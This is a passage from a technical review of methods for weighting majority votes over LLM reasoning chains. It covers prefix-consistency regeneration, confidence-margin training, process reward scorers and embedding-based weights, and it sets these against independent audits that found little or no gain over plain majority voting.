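The right-hand side is positive only if π is above one half, so the threshold is 50% again and the method has no advantage over a majority vote. On a two-option question, it can correct a wrong majority only if the rewritten endings are more accurate than the originals.

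With more than two answers, the method can help even if accuracy stays the same. Suppose 30% of the chains give the right answer and reproduce it 60% of the time, while 35% share one wrong answer and reproduce it 40% of the time. The remaining chains are scattered over many other answers, and each answer is as common after rewriting as before. A majority vote returns the wrong answer. These are the average weights per chain:

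| Version | Right answer | Most common wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.300 | 0.350 |
| Quadratic | 0.240 | 0.245 |
| Cubic | 0.210 | 0.193 |

Only the cubic version returns the right answer, because it gives the least weight to answers that appeared only once in a pair.

Iwase and colleagues prove a second theorem for any number of answers. The method finds the right answer if that answer has more matching pairs than every wrong answer and also appears most often across the original and rewritten chains combined. They checked the first condition on questions where a model had both right and wrong chains. On FrontierScience-Olympiad, it held for 64% of these questions with GPT-OSS-120B and 36% with two smaller models. On AIME 2025, it held for between 74% and 100%, depending on the model.

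### Results at equal token budgets

The experiments used five open reasoning models: GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B from OpenAI, Nemotron3-30B and Nemotron2-9B from NVIDIA, and Ministral3-14B from Mistral. The benchmarks were FrontierScience-Olympiad and three mathematics competitions: AIME 2025, BRUMO 2025 and HMMT February 2026. Each model wrote 128 chains per question (64 for Ministral3-14B), and every voting method drew from these chains until it had used the same number of tokens. This total included the rewritten endings, which increased the tokens per chain by 25 to 34% for four of the models and by 49 to 60% for Ministral3-14B.

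The table compares prefix consistency on FrontierScience-Olympiad with DeepConf's score for the end of the chain and with P(True), the model's own rating. The last three columns give the AUROC within each question, averaged over the questions that had both right and wrong chains.

| Model | Right answers reproduced | Wrong answers reproduced | Prefix consistency | DeepConf | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
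| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 22.3% | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 55.4% | 14.0% | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Nemotron3-30B | 50.9% | 24.7% | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Nemotron2-9B | 45.0% | 37.5% | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Ministral3-14B | 56.4% | 26.0% | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.47 |

With one rewrite per chain, the AUROC is 0.5 plus half the gap between the two reproduction rates. Nemotron2-9B's gap is 7.4 points, so its AUROC is about 0.54, barely above chance.

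Prefix consistency had the highest AUROC in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark. DeepConf was highest in two, both with GPT-OSS-120B (on HMMT and AIME), and P(True) was highest in three, all with Nemotron2-9B.

For Ministral3-14B, DeepConf and P(True) were worse than chance at telling correct chains from incorrect ones on all four benchmarks. Keeping only the 10% of chains with the most confident endings therefore cut accuracy from 69.9% to 35.3% on BRUMO and from 56.9% to 30.4% on AIME, at 5 million tokens per question. Reversing the scores would have helped, but discovering this requires testing on questions with known answers.

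The gains in accuracy from prefix consistency are much smaller than that loss. These are the results at 1 million tokens per question.

| Model and benchmark | Majority vote | Linear | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, FrontierScience-Olympiad | 49.5% | 49.6% | 50.4% |
| Nemotron3-30B, FrontierScience-Olympiad | 46.8% | 48.1% | 48.6% |
| Ministral3-14B, FrontierScience-Olympiad | 14.1% | 16.0% | 17.0% |
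| Ministral3-14B, AIME 2025 | 53.5% | 58.3% | 59.5% |
| Nemotron3-30B, AIME 2025 | 96.6% | 96.4% | 96.3% |

The cubic version scored up to 0.4 points more than the quadratic on the first three rows. The linear column shows how much of the gain comes from counting the rewritten answers as extra votes. These votes add almost nothing for GPT-OSS-120B, but they account for 4.8 of the 6 points Ministral3-14B gains on AIME. Its rewritten answers there were also more accurate on average than its originals.

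Iwase and colleagues' main result is that the cubic version needed a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens than a majority vote to reach the majority vote's plateau, and 21 times fewer in the best case. They define reaching the plateau as closing 99% of the gap between single-sample accuracy and the best accuracy the majority vote achieves. The 21-fold reduction comes from GPT-OSS-120B on FrontierScience-Olympiad, where that gap runs from 33.8% to 50.0%. A majority vote needs 107,000 tokens per question to close 90% of the gap and 2.5 million to close 99%, while the cubic version needs about 56,000 and 120,000. The reduction is therefore about twofold at an accuracy of 48.4% and 21-fold at 49.8%. As with the token reductions that Taubenfeld and colleagues reported, most of it comes from the flat end of the majority vote's accuracy curve.

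The comparison with P(True) slightly favours the new method because Iwase and colleagues used the raw scores as weights. They left out Taubenfeld and colleagues' tuned temperature to avoid fitting a setting to their benchmarks, which affects the accuracy figures but not the AUROC. Even so, a simple rating of 0 or 1 did better than prefix consistency in a few cases. On HMMT with GPT-OSS-120B, weighting by this rating gave 80.7% accuracy at 5 million tokens, against 78.2% for the quadratic version and 76.3% for the majority vote. The same kind of rating was the least useful signal in Taubenfeld and colleagues' tests, so the ranking of signals doesn't carry over reliably from one set of models to another.

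### Where rewriting does not help

Nemotron2-9B gained nothing on FrontierScience-Olympiad, where at 1 million tokens the cubic version scored 19.9% and the majority vote scored 20.3%. The model's wrong answers stayed the same after rewriting almost as often as its right ones.

A good AUROC did not guarantee a better vote either. Ministral3-14B had an AUROC of 0.71 on HMMT, but the quadratic version scored 44.7% at 5 million tokens, below the majority vote's 45.8%. On AIME 2025, Nemotron3-30B was already right 90.2% of the time with one chain, and the quadratic version needed 1.44 times as many tokens as a majority vote to reach the plateau. A majority vote that stopped sampling once its lead was statistically secure needed about a fifth as many.

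The average reproduction rates are too optimistic for shared errors in two ways. First, the reproduction rate of right answers fell as single-sample accuracy fell in all 20 combinations, so it is lowest on the hard questions where the majority is most likely to be wrong. Second, the rate for wrong answers is an average over all wrong chains, including one-off slips. An error that most chains share should reappear more often than a slip, because the model tends to make it whenever it attempts the question. If 70% of chains reach the same wrong answer, even a complete restart would reproduce it 70% of the time.

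Cutting the chain earlier gives the model more chance to abandon a wrong answer. In gpt-oss-20b, the sentence that decides the answer tends to come before the 75% cut, as the results of Scalena and colleagues show. When Iwase and colleagues moved the cut from 75% to 25% for this model on AIME, wrong answers reappeared 17.1% of the time, down from 42.6%, and right answers 73.0% of the time, down from 87.8%. But the rewritten part is then three times as long, so the same budget covers fewer chains. With a cut at 25% and three rewrites per chain, the cubic version did worse than a majority vote on all three mathematics tests at 250,000 tokens. On FrontierScience-Olympiad with 5 million tokens, however, the same settings scored 56.2%, against 54.5% for the standard ones.

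The method can return an answer that none of the original chains gave, because the rewritten endings are also counted in the vote, but this adds little in practice. Iwase and colleagues compared a perfect judge choosing among only the original answers with one that also saw the rewritten ones, and the two reached nearly the same accuracy at the same token budget.

### Training a model to give more useful confidence

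Retraining does most of the computation before the model is deployed. In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to be more confident at points in a chain where it is on course for the right answer.

During training, they cut each chain at several lengths, forced several answers at each cut, and recorded the share that were right. A probe, which is a small neural network that reads the model's internal state at the cut, learns to predict this share. Its prediction is the confidence C. The cuts are then divided into a good group B⁺, where at least half of the forced answers are right, and a bad group B⁻. The margin is the difference in average confidence between them:

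$$R_{\text{margin}} = \frac{1}{|B^+|}\sum_{b \in B^+} C_b \;-\; \frac{1}{|B^-|}\sum_{b \in B^-} C_b$$

If three good cuts have confidences of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 and two bad cuts have 0.2 and 0.4, the margin is 0.73 − 0.30 = 0.43. The main setting adds a tenth of this margin to a reward of 1 for a correct final answer or −1 for a wrong one.

The margin mostly compares points within one chain, whereas a vote compares different chains. But if every cut in a chain is good, the second term is zero and the chain's average confidence is added as a bonus, and if every cut is bad, that average is subtracted. In these cases the margin rewards high confidence in chains that are right throughout and low confidence in chains that are wrong throughout, which is what a vote needs.

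The researchers compared this with two other kinds of reinforcement learning, using the same starting model and data. One rewarded only correct final answers, and the other also rewarded the model for stating confidence that matched its accuracy. The figures are averages across benchmarks, with up to 8,000 tokens per chain.

| Training reward | Single chain | Majority vote | Confidence-weighted vote |
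|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer and margin | 62.7% | 73.3% | 74.8% |
| Right answer only | 62.9% | 71.9% | 72.3% |
| Right answer and matching stated confidence | 58.9% | 68.3% | 67.5% |

The first two models have almost the same single-sample accuracy, but the first, which was trained on the margin, does 2.5 points better in a weighted vote. More than half of that lead (1.4 points) remains in a majority vote, which ignores confidence, so the training also changed the distribution of the chains' answers. Weighting adds 1.5 points for the first model and 0.4 for the second, but lowers the third model's accuracy by 0.8.

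Training may also affect how readily a chain reconsiders an answer. On AIME 2025, the model rewarded only for right answers used far fewer self-correcting phrases than the original model. The model trained on the margin used them about as often as the original.

Averages don't show how many wrong majorities the weighting overturned, so it is hard to judge how much it helps when the most likely answer is wrong. The probe's training data was also mostly mathematics. On AIME 2025 its calibration error was 0.123, against 0.195 for the model trained on right answers alone, but on GPQA Diamond the gap was much smaller, at 0.102 against 0.110. The approach requires access to the model's weights, training questions with known answers, and many forced answers during training. After that, weighting each vote adds almost no computation, since the probe reads a state the model has already computed.

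### Combining votes with a step-by-step scorer

A process reward model is a separate model trained to estimate whether each step of a solution is correct. Han, Buntine and Shareghi (2026), in *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation*, use one to score each chain by its weakest step and combine these scores with the vote in two ways.

The first, Hybrid Majority Reward, returns the majority answer if it has at least half of the votes. Otherwise, it returns the answer of the highest-scoring chain. The scorer's mistakes therefore can't overturn a clear majority, but the scorer also can't correct a wrong answer that at least half of the chains share.

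The second, Weighted Reward-Frequency, gives each answer two numbers, its vote count and the average score of its chains. It rescales each number so that the lowest answer gets 0 and the highest gets 1, then averages the two. The scorer can then overturn a majority of any size. But with only two different answers, if one has more votes and the other has the higher average score, they always tie, however large either lead is. Suppose 127 chains give A, and one chain gives B and scores slightly above A's average. A gets 1 for votes and 0 for score, B gets 0 and 1, and both average 0.5.

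Han and colleagues tested both rules with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on 500 problems from MATH and 400 from GSMPlus, a harder variant of GSM8K, with up to 128 chains per problem. With each of three scorers, both rules did better than the majority vote and the scorer alone. The choice of rule could matter on fewer than 150 of the MATH problems, because all 128 chains were right on more than half of the 500 and none was right on about 100.

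On those problems, the majority vote reliably found the right answer when more than 60 chains gave it, and often failed when fewer than 20 did. The scorer alone found some of the right answers that few chains gave, but got some problems wrong that the majority vote got right. The second rule's advantage over the first was clearest when 20 to 40 chains were right. Han and colleagues caution that both rules may not help, or may do harm, where majority voting performs poorly.

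A better scorer did not necessarily produce a better vote. Han and colleagues trained their scorer on 40,000 labelled solutions. It scored 40.3 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the faulty step in a solution, while a public scorer trained on 1.8 million examples scored 73.5. But the weaker scorer gave the best results of the three when combined with the second rule.

The labels were imperfect because, to save work, the researchers marked every step of a solution as correct if its final answer was right. Gai and colleagues found that right answers can come with flawed reasoning, so a scorer trained this way can learn to score bad steps highly. Han and colleagues' test problems also came from the same source as much of the training data or closely resembled it, and other kinds of questions would probably need a new scorer. Using the scorer also means running a second model on every step of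 every chain.

### Weights for open-ended, image and audio questions

Process reward models are mostly trained on mathematics and can't check a chain against a picture or a recording. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (Ghinassi, La and Ong, 2026) uses a separate embedding model for this. The model converts text, images, audio and video into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that items with similar content have similar numbers.

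An auxiliary model splits each chain into steps, and the embedding model converts the steps and the question's media into vectors. Grounding scores measure how closely the steps match the nearest piece of image, audio or video. Coherence scores measure, for example, how similar each step is to the next. The chain's weight can be either kind of score or a combination. For free-text answers, a language model groups answers that mean the same thing before the votes are counted.

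The benchmark was UNO-Bench, which has separate sets of questions about audio, about images, and about both together. The questions about both come in multiple-choice and open-ended forms. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and the open model MiniCPM-o 4.5 each answered every question six times. In the main experiments, the system always returned the majority answer, and the weights changed only the confidence attached to it. The results therefore show how well that confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones.

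Compared with plain agreement, the combined score raised the average AUROC from 0.593 to 0.605 for Gemini and from 0.656 to 0.660 for MiniCPM. On the open-ended questions, it improved Gemini's AUROC by 4% and lowered MiniCPM's by 1.2%. With six answers, many questions have the same level of agreement, so Ghinassi and colleagues also compared questions only with others at the same level. Much of the apparent signal then disappeared. The grounding score's AUROC for Gemini on image questions fell from 0.73 to 0.58, so the score had mostly reflected the vote count.

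They also swapped each question's media with another question's, to check whether grounding depends on the pictures and sounds. The grounding score became less informative, by 0.027 on average, but the confidence computed from the weighted votes hardly changed. The vote divides each chain's weight by the total for the question, so a factor common to all six weights cancels out. The normalized weights therefore don't show whether all the chains used the picture or all ignored it.

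The coherence scores have a flaw that rewards premature commitment. When a model jumps straight to an answer, its one-step chain has no transitions to measure, so the system gives it the maximum value on three of the measures.

The method needs the text of the chain, the embedding model and the auxiliary model, but no access to the language model's probabilities or internal states and no extra calls to it. It barely helped in the study's worst case, Gemini's audio questions. Agreement there had an AUROC of 0.45, so answers with more votes were slightly more likely to be wrong, and the combined score raised this only to 0.47. The average distance of the six answers' embeddings from their centre, a simpler measure that ignores the reasoning, reached 0.67. This measure gives one number per question, so it can flag a doubtful answer but can't choose a better one.

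## Independent tests of voting and weighting

Designers of weighting methods usually also choose the models, benchmarks and settings for testing them. Two studies from 2026 tested voting and weighting without proposing a new method. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, counted how often a majority vote makes a model worse on hard science questions and looked for a signal that would predict this. Althoubi (2026) compared seven kinds of weighted vote with the plain majority on eight models. Neither found a confidence signal that beat the majority vote, which seems to contradict most of the designers' results.

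### Losing on most questions, gaining on average

Bahuguna sampled 64 chains for each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions from two small models without a reasoning mode, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. Bahuguna drew hypotheses from 47 of the questions, then fixed them and the thresholds for passing before analysing the other 151. The central prediction was that a vote over 64 chains would be less accurate than a single chain on at least a third of the questions. This happened on 60.3% of the 151 questions with Qwen and 65.6% with Llama.

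| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one chain | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Accuracy of a majority vote over 64 chains | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Questions on which voting lowered accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Largest loss on one question | 47 points | 46 points |
| Largest gain on one question | 66 points | 70 points |

Voting can lower accuracy on most questions and still raise the average, because the vote converges on the model's most likely answer. If that answer is wrong, the vote will almost always be wrong, even on a question that a single chain would sometimes get right. Suppose a model is right 20% of the time on six questions out of ten, where its most likely answer is wrong, and 55% of the time on the other four. A single chain averages 34%. A large vote gets the six wrong and the four right, for an average of 40%. Accuracy falls by 20 points on each of the six and rises by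 45 points on each of the four.

The largest gains and losses in the table fit this account. A vote lowers accuracy on a question only if some wrong answer is more common than the right one. In that case, fewer than half of the chains give the right answer, so the loss stays below 50 points. With four options, the right answer can win the vote with just over a quarter of the chains, so a gain can come close to 75 points.

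The percentages of harmed questions overstate the damage from voting. A vote over all 64 chains is either right or wrong, so a question counts as harmed whenever the vote was wrong and at least one chain was right. A fall in accuracy from 2% to zero counts the same as a fall from 47% to zero. Voting still gets slightly more of these 198 questions right than a single chain does. Qwen's gain disappeared on the 151 held-out questions, which were harder than the first 47. One chain and a vote over 64 chains both scored 31.8% on them. Llama is the weaker test case because its single-chain accuracy is barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

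### Three signals that gave no warning

If a system knew which questions voting would get wrong, it could answer those from a single chain, which might still be right. Bahuguna estimates that choosing the best number of chains for each question would add 10 to 12 points to Qwen's single-sample accuracy and 11 to 14 to Llama's. Choosing that number requires a signal that doesn't depend on knowing the right answers, and Bahuguna tried three candidates.

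The first test used agreement among chains to decide how many to sample. The system samples eight chains and accepts their most common answer if at least 75% of them gave it. Otherwise it votes over 64. This scored 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, a tenth of a point below always voting over 64, and none of 22 combinations of sample size and threshold did meaningfully better. It used about 37% fewer chains for Qwen and 29% fewer for Llama. High agreement wasn't a good sign that the answer was right. When at least 75% of Qwen's chains agreed, their answer was right 52.5% of the time. For Llama it was right 28.6% of the time, slightly less often than when fewer than half of its chains agreed (30.4%). Bahuguna does not explain this and lists it as an open problem.

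Token entropy did no better. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, and it is zero when one token has all the probability. The system sampled four chains and accepted their most common answer if the average entropy per token was low. Bahuguna picked the threshold on the same 151 questions used for scoring, which favours the method, but the method still only matched a vote over 64 chains.

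Entropy averaged over a whole chain mostly measured how predictable the prose was, because the chains averaged 602 tokens and only one of them was the answer. In a sample of 2,560 chains, average entropy was 0.2232 for the whole chain, 0.2237 without the answer token, and 0.0536 for the answer token alone.

The obvious fix is to measure confidence at the answer itself. Bahuguna sampled another 64 chains per question from Qwen and recorded the answer-token margin, which is the log-probability of the option letter the model wrote minus that of the best other letter:

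$$\text{margin} = \log P(\text{chosen letter}) - \log P(\text{best other letter})$$

If the model gives B a probability of 0.9 and C a probability of 0.1, the margin is log 9, or about 2.2. A margin of 10 means the chosen letter is about 22,000 times as probable as the runner-up.

Margins were very large even for chains that contradicted the majority. Bahuguna registered two thresholds for these dissenting chains and tested them once, on 69 questions that no earlier analysis had used. The chains' median margin was at least 20.4, so the model typically assigned its minority answer more than 700 million times the probability of the next option. At least 75.5% of the dissenting chains had a margin above 10.

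The margin is a weak guide to which questions the model finds easy, but it is no guide to which of two disagreeing chains to believe, which is the comparison a weighted vote depends on. Across all 198 questions, 82.0% of the right chains had a margin above 10, against 76.2% of the wrong ones, a difference of 5.9 points (95% interval 1.6 to 9.9). Bahuguna also compared right and wrong chains for the same question, on the 186 questions that had both. There, the right chains exceeded 10 slightly less often, with a difference of −1.4 points (interval −5.0 to +2.1).

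Bahuguna infers that the chain has committed to an answer before the model writes the letter, so the letter only records that choice. This fits the finding by Scalena and colleagues that a model's answer becomes stable well before its reasoning stops. It would also mean that the model's confidence at the end is as high for a chain that committed too early to a wrong answer as for one that reasoned to the right answer.

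The margin result comes from one model. Bahuguna also generated chains with a second model, but 29% of them hit the limit of 6,144 tokens. Scoring only the chains that finished would have favoured quick answers, so Bahuguna did not evaluate the second model's chains. Bahuguna measured the margin but did not use it in a vote, so a rule that reacts only to unusually low margins remains untested.

### How reasoning makes wrong answers more alike

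Bahuguna lacked the resources to test reasoning models, and Althoubi took up that question. A reasoning model usually differs from an ordinary one in training data, size and vocabulary as well. Qwen3 avoids this problem because the same weights can run with reasoning on or off. It writes out a solution in both modes, but uses about 4.5 times as many tokens with reasoning on.

Althoubi ran the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions both ways, along with two Olmo 3 reasoning models and two ordinary Gemma 3 models. Each of these eight configurations answered 1,171 questions eight times, for a total of 74,944 chains. The questions came from MATH-500, AIME, GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and AMC, the contest that precedes AIME.

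The study measures how concentrated a model's mistakes are with a collision index, the probability that two wrong chains for the same question, drawn at random, give the same answer. For n wrong chains, of which nₐ gave the wrong answer a:

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

If five chains are wrong and four of them give the same answer, the index is (4 × 3)/(5 × 4) = 0.6. It is 1 if all the wrong chains agree and 0 if no two do.

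When fewer than half the chains are right, the result of a majority vote can depend on how concentrated the wrong answers are. Suppose three of eight chains are right. If the five wrong ones split 4 and 1, as in the example, the vote returns the wrong answer by four votes to three. If they split 2, 1, 1 and 1, the index is 0.1 and the right answer wins by three votes to two.

Switching reasoning on raised the index in all ten comparisons of model size and benchmark.

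| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

On the mathematics tests, part of the change is that the model produces fewer distinct answers with reasoning. The 8-billion-parameter model gave 339 distinct answers on MATH-500 with reasoning and 522 without. On the multiple-choice tests, it used every option with or without reasoning, but its mistakes were more concentrated on one option with reasoning.

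With reasoning on, the model makes fewer mistakes, and those that remain come from harder questions, which might attract more uniform errors. To check whether this explained the rise in the index, Althoubi repeated the comparison using only questions on which both settings had at least two wrong chains. The index rose in all nine cases with enough such questions, and the typical rise was nearly as large (0.124, against 0.133 before). The evidence is the consistent direction of the differences, which are individually noisy, since only three of the nine have intervals that exclude zero. The ten comparisons also come from just two sets of weights.

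Voting should suffer from this, but overall it hardly did, because reasoning also reduced the number of questions that voting could get wrong. Althoubi counts a question as at risk if fewer than half of its chains are right. On average, 36.9% of questions were at risk without reasoning and 13.6% with it. The proportional reduction was largest on AMC, where the 32-billion-parameter model's share fell from 31.4% to 4.8%, and smallest on GPQA Diamond, where the 8-billion-parameter model's share fell from 47.0% to 33.9%. When most chains were right, the vote was wrong at most 0.2% of the time.

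On MATH-500, going from one chain to eight and voting fixed a quarter of the errors, both with and without reasoning. Accuracy rose by an average of 1.1 points for the four reasoning settings and 3.5 points for the four without reasoning. The gain was smaller with reasoning because those settings already had 95 to 96% right with one chain, which left far fewer errors to fix.

A direct test of the harm from concentrated errors uses only questions where one to three of the eight chains were right. Voting still gave the right answer on 9.8% of these questions with reasoning and 14.4% without. The gap is in the expected direction, but a similar gap would arise by chance about one time in ten, and Althoubi doesn't claim the effect is confirmed.

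Althoubi proposes that concentrated errors explain why agreement failed as a signal in Bahuguna's study. This can be only part of the explanation, since Bahuguna's models had no reasoning mode. But the table shows that wrong answers on GPQA Diamond often coincide even without reasoning, at a rate of 0.61 to 0.65, compared with 0.33 for random guessing among three wrong options.

### 280 weighted votes against the majority

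Althoubi then tested whether weighting could recover any of the questions that the majority vote lost. Six weightings used one signal each: the output of a small classifier applied to the model's internal state, token entropy, log-probability, chain length, agreement, and the number of hedging words such as "maybe". The seventh combined all six in proportions learned from MATH-500. The seven weightings, eight models and five benchmarks make 280 combinations.

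The weighted vote did not significantly beat the majority vote in any of the 280 tests after a Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence from each test when there are many. Even without the correction, only five tests passed the usual 5% threshold, fewer than the roughly 14 that chance alone would produce if every test had enough data. The weighted and majority votes agreed on 98.5% of the 65,576 decisions. On the remaining 1,010, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time.

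Voting and weighting sometimes agree by construction. If each chain's weight is the share of chains that gave the same answer, an answer with n of eight chains has a total weight of n × n/8, so the most common answer still wins. This weighting accounts for 40 of the 280 combinations. In all eight models, the learned combination relied on agreement among chains more than on any other signal, so it would rarely overturn the most common answer either.

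The test is also too small to rule out a modest benefit. The 1,010 differing decisions average 3.6 per combination. To stay significant after the correction, a weighting would need to win about 13 differing decisions and lose none. The chance of 13 wins in a row from a fair coin is 0.00012, and the threshold for the best of 280 results is 0.00018. Most combinations could not have passed even if the weights had been right every time. Overall, weighting won 56.3% of the 1,010 decisions, a net gain of about 130, or roughly 0.2 points of accuracy. Those decisions overlap, because the same question can appear once for each weighting, so they are weaker evidence than 1,010 separate questions would be.

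Another of Althoubi's results is more worrying for anyone who wants to use the same confidence signal across models and settings. In the learned combination, the log-probability of the answer had a negative weight in all four reasoning models and a positive one in three of the four others. For Qwen3-8B, the sign changed even though the model weights were the same, from +0.129 with reasoning off to −0.176 with it on, so higher confidence in an answer counted against it when reasoning was on. At 32 billion parameters, the weight was negative in both modes. A system that always gives more weight to more confident answers could therefore be weighting its votes backwards, as happened with DeepConf's scores for Ministral3-14B.

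### Other tests of token confidence

DeepConf scores a chain by its least confident stretch. Shorter chains tend to be right more often, so Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, tested whether this score adds anything to counting tokens. Mallappa sampled 16 chains for each of 200 MATH-500 problems and 300 GSM8K problems, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

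| How chains were ranked | AUROC within a question, MATH-500 | AUROC within a question, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest chain first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest-window confidence | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Lowest-window confidence, effect of length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Once Mallappa removed the effect of length, the score was no better than chance. Confidence drifts slowly up and down over a chain, so a longer chain has more chances to include a low stretch, and its minimum is lower for that reason alone. To check this, Mallappa took chains of at least 6,144 tokens and measured the lowest window over longer and longer openings of each. The score kept falling as the openings grew, but it fell far less when Mallappa shuffled the tokens, which destroys the slow drift.

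In the same recordings, confidence dropped sharply at words such as "wait" and recovered over about 50 tokens. The drop looked the same in right and wrong chains, but wrong chains contained somewhat more of these words (on MATH-500, 6.7 per thousand tokens against 5.8). A low score therefore partly reflects how often a chain stopped to rethink, whether or not rethinking helped.

Voting with only the best-scoring 6 to 75% of the chains gave accuracies of 89.0 to 92.0% on MATH-500, compared with 92.0% for a majority vote over all chains, and 87.7 to 93.3% on GSM8K, compared with 91.0%. No scoring method consistently improved on the full majority vote. The chains in this audit were much shorter than those DeepConf was built for. They averaged 3,761 tokens on MATH-500, and 44% of those with an answer were shorter than a single 2,048-token window, so their lowest-window score was just the average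 over the whole chain. Fu and colleagues' runs of Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024 work out at about 13,000 tokens per chain.

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, compared four measures of token confidence on five reasoning models from the Qwen3, gpt-oss and Gemma 4 families. For every pairing of model and measure, confidence was better at ranking questions by difficulty than at ranking chains for the same question. With gpt-oss-20b, all four measures were close to chance at ranking chains for the same question. The results differ from Bahuguna's in that, for four of the five models, confidence in the final answer's tokens separated right from wrong chains better than confidence in the rest of the text did. Bahuguna's Qwen2.5 has no reasoning mode and answered with a single letter, so the difference could come from the kind of model or the answer format.

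Even a confidence signal that scores every right chain above every wrong one may not change the result of a vote if the weights differ too little. For example, one right chain with confidence 2 loses to four wrong chains with confidence 1 each.

Information about a question's difficulty appears early in a chain, and information about the chain's correctness appears near the end. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues therefore used confidence at the start of the chains to decide how many to sample, and confidence near the end to weight them. Their method scored 79.54%, against 78.71% for a majority vote that always used 256 chains, and needed 82.4% fewer tokens. The saving came from adjusting the number of chains. The benefit of the weights varied from model to model.

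Two smaller results are similar. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026), a system that carries out tasks on websites votes over ten candidate actions at each step. The best version of DeepConf raised its success rate on one test from 43.2% to 43.8%. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a model trained to state its confidence answered each TriviaQA question 16 times. Weighting the answers by stated confidence gave 79.05% accuracy, compared with 78.59% for the majority vote and 77.75% for taking the most confident answer.

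### Why the designers found gains and the outside tests did not

Side by side, the results conflict less than their titles suggest.

| Test | Chains per question | Change from the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Taubenfeld and colleagues, P(True) weights | 10 | +1.1% (relative) |
| Althoubi, seven weightings | 8 | about +0.2 points |
| *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, best DeepConf version | 10 | +0.6 points |
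| *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* | 16 | +0.5 points |
| Fu and colleagues, weights only | 512 | 0 to +0.2 points |
| Fu and colleagues, most confident 10% only | 512 | +0.9 to +1.5 points |

Weighting alone adds about a percentage point of accuracy or less, no matter who runs the test. So whether a study reports a gain or a null result depends largely on how many questions it uses and what the method does besides weighting.

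**Size of the test.** Althoubi's data show few significant differences mainly because there were too few questions. Strict correction matters less, since almost nothing passed without it either. Taubenfeld and colleagues had about 17,000 questions for each of nine models and report that their pooled improvements are strongly significant. A one-point gain is about 170 questions per model in their study, but five questions on Althoubi's largest benchmark and less than one on AIME. Small tests also weaken the results of other people who design weighting methods. The 6 points that Iwase and colleagues gained for one model on AIME 2025 are about two problems, and their error bars cover only the variation from which chains were sampled.

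Althoubi used eight chains, while method designers have used up to 512. Eight is too few for DeepConf's strict filter, which needs hundreds. But the small number doesn't explain why Althoubi's results differ from those of Taubenfeld and colleagues, whose weights helped more in votes of five chains than in votes of ten. If anything, using only eight chains should have favored weighting.

On easy mathematics, there was almost no room to improve on the majority vote. In Mallappa's MATH-500 runs, the vote solved 184 of 200 problems and at least one chain was right on 185, so a perfect judge could have gained only one problem. Iwase and colleagues saw little benefit from their own method in the two cases where a single chain was already within about 10 points of the majority vote's best result. Hard questions left more to gain. On TriviaQA, a perfect judge would have scored 87.19%, which is 8.6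 points above the majority vote, but the trained confidence gained only half a point. On GPQA Diamond, most of Qwen3-8B's chains were wrong on 47% of the questions, which also left plenty to gain, but the weights failed because they carried too little information.

Althoubi tested weighting but not filtering, which discards chains, and acknowledges this limit. Fu and colleagues' findings fit Althoubi's null result for weighting, since almost all of DeepConf's gain came from filtering. Independent tests of filtering have had mixed results. Mallappa found no consistent benefit with 16 short chains, Yang and colleagues found a gain with 128, and Iwase and colleagues found that it seriously harmed Ministral3-14B's performance.

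Neither Bahuguna nor Althoubi tried regeneration, which rewrites part of a chain to see whether its answer stays the same. This is the most important gap in the null results, because regeneration depends on the chain itself rather than the model's confidence in its last few tokens. For Ministral3-14B on AIME 2025, at a million tokens per question, three token-based weightings scored 52.3 to 53.3%, against 53.5% for the majority vote and 59.5% for regeneration. Some of what regeneration measures is probably popularity, which the vote count already contains. But popularity can't overturn a majority, and regeneration also beat the majority vote's best result for this model, which was 57.6% with 5 million tokens. Nobody has yet run regeneration on ordinary models like Bahuguna's, or with Althoubi's statistical safeguards.

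**Choice and scale of the signal.** Bahuguna's margin and P(True) both come from the probability of one token. The margin measures how strongly the model favored the answer letter it wrote, while P(True) comes from asking the model to judge the finished chain. P(True) ranked chains better than chance in tests by Taubenfeld and colleagues, whose models included the Qwen2.5 family that Bahuguna used. It saved 46% of the chains with their tuned rescaling and 32% without it, so tuning explains only part of the gain.

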